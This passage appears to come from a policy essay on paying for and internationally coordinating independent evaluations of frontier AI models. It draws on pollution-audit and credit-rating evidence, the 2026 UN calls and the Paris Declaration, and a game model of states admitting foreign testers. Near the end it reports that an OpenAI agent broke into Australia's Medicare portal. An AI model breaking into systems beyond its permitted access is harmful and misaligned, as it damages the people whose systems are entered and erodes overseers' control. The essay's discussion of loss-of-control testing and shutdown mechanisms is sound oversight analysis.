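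The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the effect shrank by a third to almost a half, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

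The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them as a package. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together. For example, if auditors earned more but nobody repeated their readings, they could keep the extra money and still take bribes. If inspectors repeated readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

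Gujarat made only some of the changes permanent. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but was still not doing repeat on-site checks four years later. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the permanent scheme works.

### How far factories resemble AI developers

In both cases, a company may pay someone to report a danger that mostly threatens other people. The Gujarat results are strong evidence that this arrangement can corrupt reports even when the rules provide penalties for dishonest auditors. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in several ways.

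Anyone with the right equipment can measure chimney smoke, so a second measurement can expose a false reading. But two AI evaluators can honestly get different scores, and a bonus for matching each other could encourage both to use the same easy test. A consortium would do better to reward evaluators for finding planted flaws like those described earlier.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If only three evaluators were certified for a risk, a developer would soon know them all, and random assignment would do less to prevent favours. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, while a pollution auditor only needs to reach the chimney or the drain.

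The factories had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits. Better incentives for AI evaluators could make their findings more accurate, but developers might still ignore those findings if no regulator is ready to act.

Dishonesty may also be a smaller problem in AI evaluation than lack of time, access or good methods. Paying from a central pool would not fix bad methods, but the consortium could set a fee high enough to cover careful work.

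### The credit-rating agencies

A credit rating, like an AI evaluation, is partly a judgement about an event that may never happen. Agencies rate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that rated bundles of debt at the same agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they come from an industry with skilled analysts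 and well-known firms that have reputations to protect.

In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings up front. This makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the borrower can still hire another agency next time. An AI evaluator paid in advance would likewise face pressure to give favorable results if the developer chose who tested its next model.

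Following the model of payment by investors, a consortium could also get money from insurers and large customers, who want to know which models are dangerous. Their money would give them influence over what it tested, and they might care most about risks to their own businesses. They would also have little reason to subscribe if the consortium published its findings, so subscriptions could fund extra services but probably not the main tests.

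### A levy and fixed prices

With a levy, every large developer pays into a common pool, and the consortium chooses and pays the evaluators. If five developers together earned $200 billion a year from AI, a levy of 0.07% would raise $140 million. A developer would pay the same whether its model passed or failed, and it would save nothing by submitting fewer models.

Developers could still gain leverage if the levy were voluntary. A developer with half the combined revenue would pay $70 million and could threaten to leave, like the largest country in the earlier example. If the levy were compulsory, governments would gain leverage by controlling the rate, and developers could lobby them to lower it. Fixing the rate by law for five years would limit both kinds of pressure. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a pool, but it did not test a levy, because the researchers raised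 the money and the plants under the new rules did not pay for their audits.

The consortium would also need to decide what to pay for each test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest fixed prices, partly so that the consortium could pay more for tests of neglected risks. Under the assumptions above, six weeks of a team's work costs $250,000. If five evaluators wanted to test for cyber risks and none for manipulation, the consortium could raise the price of a manipulation test to $350,000.

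A fixed price also gives evaluators a reason to rush. A team that stopped after four weeks would save about $83,000, so the consortium would have to check the work. The consortium should pay for computing separately, at cost, because otherwise evaluators would lose money on the longest agent runs.

Competition law, which also makes joint pauses risky, is a bigger obstacle. Evaluators that agreed on what to charge, or developers that agreed on what to pay, would be competitors fixing prices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the law covers non-profit organisations too, and suggest that regulators could mandate the prices or that the law might allow an exception. A regulator with legal authority to set prices would be safer than relying on an exception. The consortium could also buy the tests with its own money and announce what it was willing to pay, but it would have to keep evaluators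 and developers out of that decision.

### Philanthropy and free computing

Philanthropists can move faster than governments and can pay for work that no developer wants. They mainly influence which risks evaluators study. A foundation that pays only for research on biological weapons, for example, can leave other dangers unexamined without changing any findings. A donor who owns shares in an AI company also has a financial interest in what evaluators find.

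CERN's convention allows its director-general to accept gifts only if any conditions attached are consistent with the organisation's purposes. A consortium could adopt the same rule, publish every gift and limit each donor to, say, 10% of the consortium's budget. Philanthropy would suit start-up costs and experimental methods better than routine testing, which has to continue after a donor loses interest.

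Free computing or model access can be worth as much as a cash contribution. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to HM Treasury. The government is investing £100 million in it. The credits show how large a supplier's contribution can become, although they are not for the AI Security Institute. If a public body builds its work around free models, the supplier gains leverage because it can end the offer or change the terms.

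In the estimate above, free model use could save a consortium up to $26 million a year, or about a fifth of its budget. Developers should provide the model being tested for free as a condition of taking part. The consortium should pay for any other AI systems it uses, particularly those that grade the results, so that no developer can interrupt the tests by withdrawing free access.

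## Obstacles between states

Even a well-funded consortium would depend on states letting outsiders test their companies' models. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But governments disagree about whether any international body should have authority over it.

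### The September call

The President of the Republic of Finland published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Its signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
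3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission signed too.

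Published counts of signatories differ. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries plus the Commission, while *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists 22 countries. The counts probably differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which makes 22 names with the Commission's and 21 without it. The call stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so the total could grow.

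The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers, had not signed the call, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India. The call also commits its signatories to very little, because they mostly asked others to act.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The French government argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it makes potentially harmful cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get.

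Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who spoke for the United States, said talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China's position is hard to test because it risks little by supporting oversight in principle while the United States is certain to refuse it.

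Britain had not signed the call, but that week Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

Three company heads and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, also addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises most of their requests.

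| Speaker | Testing and control | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Fast, accurate reporting, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways for states to verify commitments, and narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Notification of incidents that matter to global security |
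| Yoshua Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting system |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Wider use of open-source AI tools | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did |

The companies have commercial reasons to want common standards, which would spare them from meeting different rules in each country and impose the same costs on their rivals. But Altman also told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, and said they could do so if they chose to.

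### The Paris Declaration

The text that the Dutch government published in November goes further than the September call, because its signatories made promises of their own. It contains three commitments:

- Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially misuse and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository.
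- Everyone involved will be accountable according to their role. Developers will disclose capabilities and known risks, and build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
- The parties will share information, report incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The declaration's wording lets signatories do little. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without giving any evaluator new access. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive" and sets no deadlines or penalties. On incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The promise to publish in a standard format is more useful because outsiders can check whether anyone keeps it.

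Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain signed, as did Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, India, Germany and the European Commission did not. No Chinese developer signed. Of the six companies that had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, only Anthropic and OpenAI did.

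Together, the two texts have support from 24 countries and the Commission. All ten members of the Network of national evaluators except South Korea and the United States backed at least one text. The Network therefore already includes most of the governments that have testing expertise and want common standards.

The next opportunity is the G20, whose summit the United States hosts in Miami in mid-December 2026. Britain then takes over the presidency. No draft of Burnham's proposed agreement was known in early December. Britain would have to choose between a text that the United States and China could both accept, which would probably be narrow, and a stronger one that they might refuse.

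### The American objection

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI in principle. A year before the 2026 meeting, Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

He explained why at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to SpaceDaily, he said that too many international forums maintain "a general atmosphere of fear" and that obsession with risk becomes an excuse for bureaucracy and centralisation. In his view, policies made in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". A body that can decide which AI systems people may use has great power over them, whatever its founders intended.

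Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House opposes giving transnational organisations authority over AI standards, partly because it fears that Russia and China could shape them.

The argument is also partly economic. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said in June that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, supported by partnerships among free-market economies. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) writes that President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is".

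These arguments are strongest against an international body that can block models and weaker against one that measures models and publishes the results, because governments and customers could ignore those results. American officials seem to partly accept this distinction, since they support coordination among like-minded countries on real-world harms and the US testing centre still belongs to the Network. The fear of central control also applies to national governments, including the American one, which can take a model off the market without publishing its evidence.

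### Why states hold back

Governments that accept the case for shared testing still have reasons to keep foreign testers out.

Almost any test result can help a rival state. If a test shows that a model can break into power grids, other countries learn that this is possible and may try to build the same ability. If the model does badly, they learn that they have less to fear. Governments also use commercial models, so a weakness in one can be a weakness in an army or a tax office.

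Testing can also reduce a country's lead. Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead, and it alone requires tests that delay each release by six weeks. The delay uses up almost a quarter of the lead. If both countries require the tests, the lead stays the same. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thinks this way will count any delay as a security risk.

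Foreign testers might steal secrets or slant their results. A tester could exaggerate a danger to keep a competitor's model off the market, or play down one in a model from its own country. The American testing centre's official mandate includes resisting foreign regulation of American technology, which makes such bias easier to suspect. Mixed teams and blind grading would make results harder to bias but would do nothing to stop spying.

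Governments use export controls to keep technology from rivals, but the controls can also unintentionally stop tests. On 16 November the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A Chinese institute might then lack the computers to test a large model, even one that anyone can download. Controls can also interrupt access to American models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) says that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. This was apparently when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Any foreign evaluators testing them at the time would have had to stop.

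On 16 October, China proposed its own controls. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published that month, the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

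Under these draft rules, a foreign evaluator could still test a Chinese product as an ordinary customer or download an open model. However, a Chinese developer might need a licence to install a restricted model on an evaluator's computers abroad. The rules would therefore do little to hinder tests of released models but could obstruct the deeper pre-release tests that a consortium would need most.

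Freely downloadable models create a different problem, because no government can recall them. If one country lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, people in every other country can copy them, and testing the model afterwards can only help defenders prepare. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. The companies that signed in Paris acknowledged this risk but promised nothing specific about it. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, sees a greater danger in "asymmetry", where a few companies or countries have powerful AI and everyone else does not.

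When evaluators find a dangerous ability in a frontier model, governments may at least have some time to prepare. If downloadable models trail the frontier by six months, governments have about six months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

Poorer countries have little reason to enforce standards they did not help write, especially if the tests overlook their languages and public services. Participation is uneven. Of the 24 countries behind the two autumn texts, three are African and none is in Latin America or South Asia.

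The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a broader forum whose subjects include gaps in developing countries' AI capacity, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. But it is a yearly discussion and does not train evaluators. Trusted evaluation in every region, which the September signatories requested, would require money, computing power and jobs for local staff.

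### When each state waits for the other

A game shows how these fears can keep two states from cooperating even when both would gain from it. Each state decides whether to let the other's testers examine its models. A state that admits testers loses 3 points because it exposes secrets, and the other state gains 3 points because the models it faces become safer. If both admit testers, each gains another 4 points because they can compare results and respond to a danger together. The table lists state A's points first and state B's second.

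| | B admits testers | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A admits testers** | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If state B admits testers, state A gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A loses 3 by admitting testers and nothing by refusing. B faces the same payoffs, so each state admits testers only if it expects the other to. Two states that distrust each other can therefore both keep refusing and get 0, even though each would get 4 if both admitted testers.

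Admitting testers requires a high level of trust. If state A believes that state B will cooperate with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from admitting testers and 3*p* from refusing. Admitting them is better for A only if *p* is above 75%.

Verification reduces both the loss from cooperating alone and the gain from refusing while the other state cooperates. Suppose each state reveals its secrets in stages and can tell after the first third whether the other is cooperating. A state cooperating alone then withdraws, so it loses 1 point instead of 3, and the state that refused gains 1 instead of 3. Admitting testers is now better if 4*p* − (1 − *p*) > *p*, which is true whenever *p*, the probability that the other state cooperates, is above 25%.

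States with more to hide need verification even more. If each state loses 5 points from exposed secrets instead of 3, it gets 2 when both cooperate but 3 when it refuses and the other cooperates. Each state then does better by refusing whatever the other does, so no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile. With the staged check, a state that refuses while the other cooperates gets only 1, so it does better by cooperating and getting 2. Each state would need to be about 63% sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself.

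One state with a large lead can block the agreement by itself. If state A's secrets are worth 5 points and state B's are worth 3, A refuses the agreement unless there is verification, and B refuses because it expects A to. This unequal game may describe the United States and China better than a game between equals.

Verification also exposes secrets. If the checks took away another point for cooperating, a state with 5 points at stake would get 1 point whether it cooperated or refused, and would no longer have a reason to cooperate. The checks therefore have to reveal little. For example, testers could confirm that they have the same version of a model that the developer runs by comparing the codes that identify each version. This comparison would not reveal a second model in a secret data centre, the kind of cheating that rivals would probably fear most.

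### Start with willing states, or wait

The best argument for starting with willing states is that they can already do useful work. They can test every released model without help from the US or Chinese government, agree on methods and train staff. Three American companies with powerful models, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not. Countries can also act through their own laws. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants every country to license AI companies immediately and exclude those that fail basic safety requirements. A coalition with large markets could make developers care about its tests even if their home governments don't.

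Supporters of waiting can reply that the most important evidence is in the two countries outside the coalition. Developers there would choose which unreleased models to share, and their governments could forbid them from sharing any. Strict rules might also delay new models in the coalition's countries while barely changing the global danger. Worse, an early coalition could become an entrenched bloc. If China and its partners set up a rival system, there would be two sets of standards, and each side would have political reasons to reject the other's results. Governments might also treat membership as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

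Whether a coalition should start without the United States and China depends largely on how an early start would affect their willingness to join. Suppose developers produce ten frontier models a year, and the coalition could test five of them before release. It would test 50 in ten years. If its members instead waited for both countries and then tested all ten models each year, they would match that total within the decade only if both joined in the first five years. If an early start did not make the two countries less likely to join, waiting would have no advantage. However, this comparison treats every model as equally dangerous, and the five that the coalition missed each year might be the most dangerous.

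Neither the United States nor China seems close to joining a body with real authority. The United States objects on principle, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries were moving further apart on AI governance by July. Waiting for them could therefore take many years. It makes more sense for willing states to start without them, as long as they keep their methods open to outsiders, reserve places for both countries, and avoid rules that only their own members could accept.

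### Narrow cooperation between rivals

The United States and China have reached some agreements on AI by avoiding the larger dispute. After their leaders met in Washington in September, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for handling incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

Narrow cooperation is easiest where a misunderstanding would hurt both sides. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, the company took at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell Australia, a close American ally. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. American officials could quickly call to explain that a test had gone wrong, without revealing how the model works. However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*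 (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the US-China channel, or what the two governments would tell each other.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help both sides with little downside. If China learns a better way to isolate a dangerous model during a test, Americans are safer too. The two countries could begin by sharing how to design test environments and report accidents, without sharing results for particular models. They should be more careful about sharing the tests themselves, because developers can use a good test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better.

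The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions an agreement to exchange testing methods, so such an exchange remained an expectation.

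These arrangements are also fragile. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved and that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Much also depends on the two presidents' personal relationship. Other countries are not part of the dialogue and have no right to its warnings, even though an accident could harm them just as badly. The two governments could reduce this problem by sharing technical lessons with the Network and warning any third country that an incident affects.
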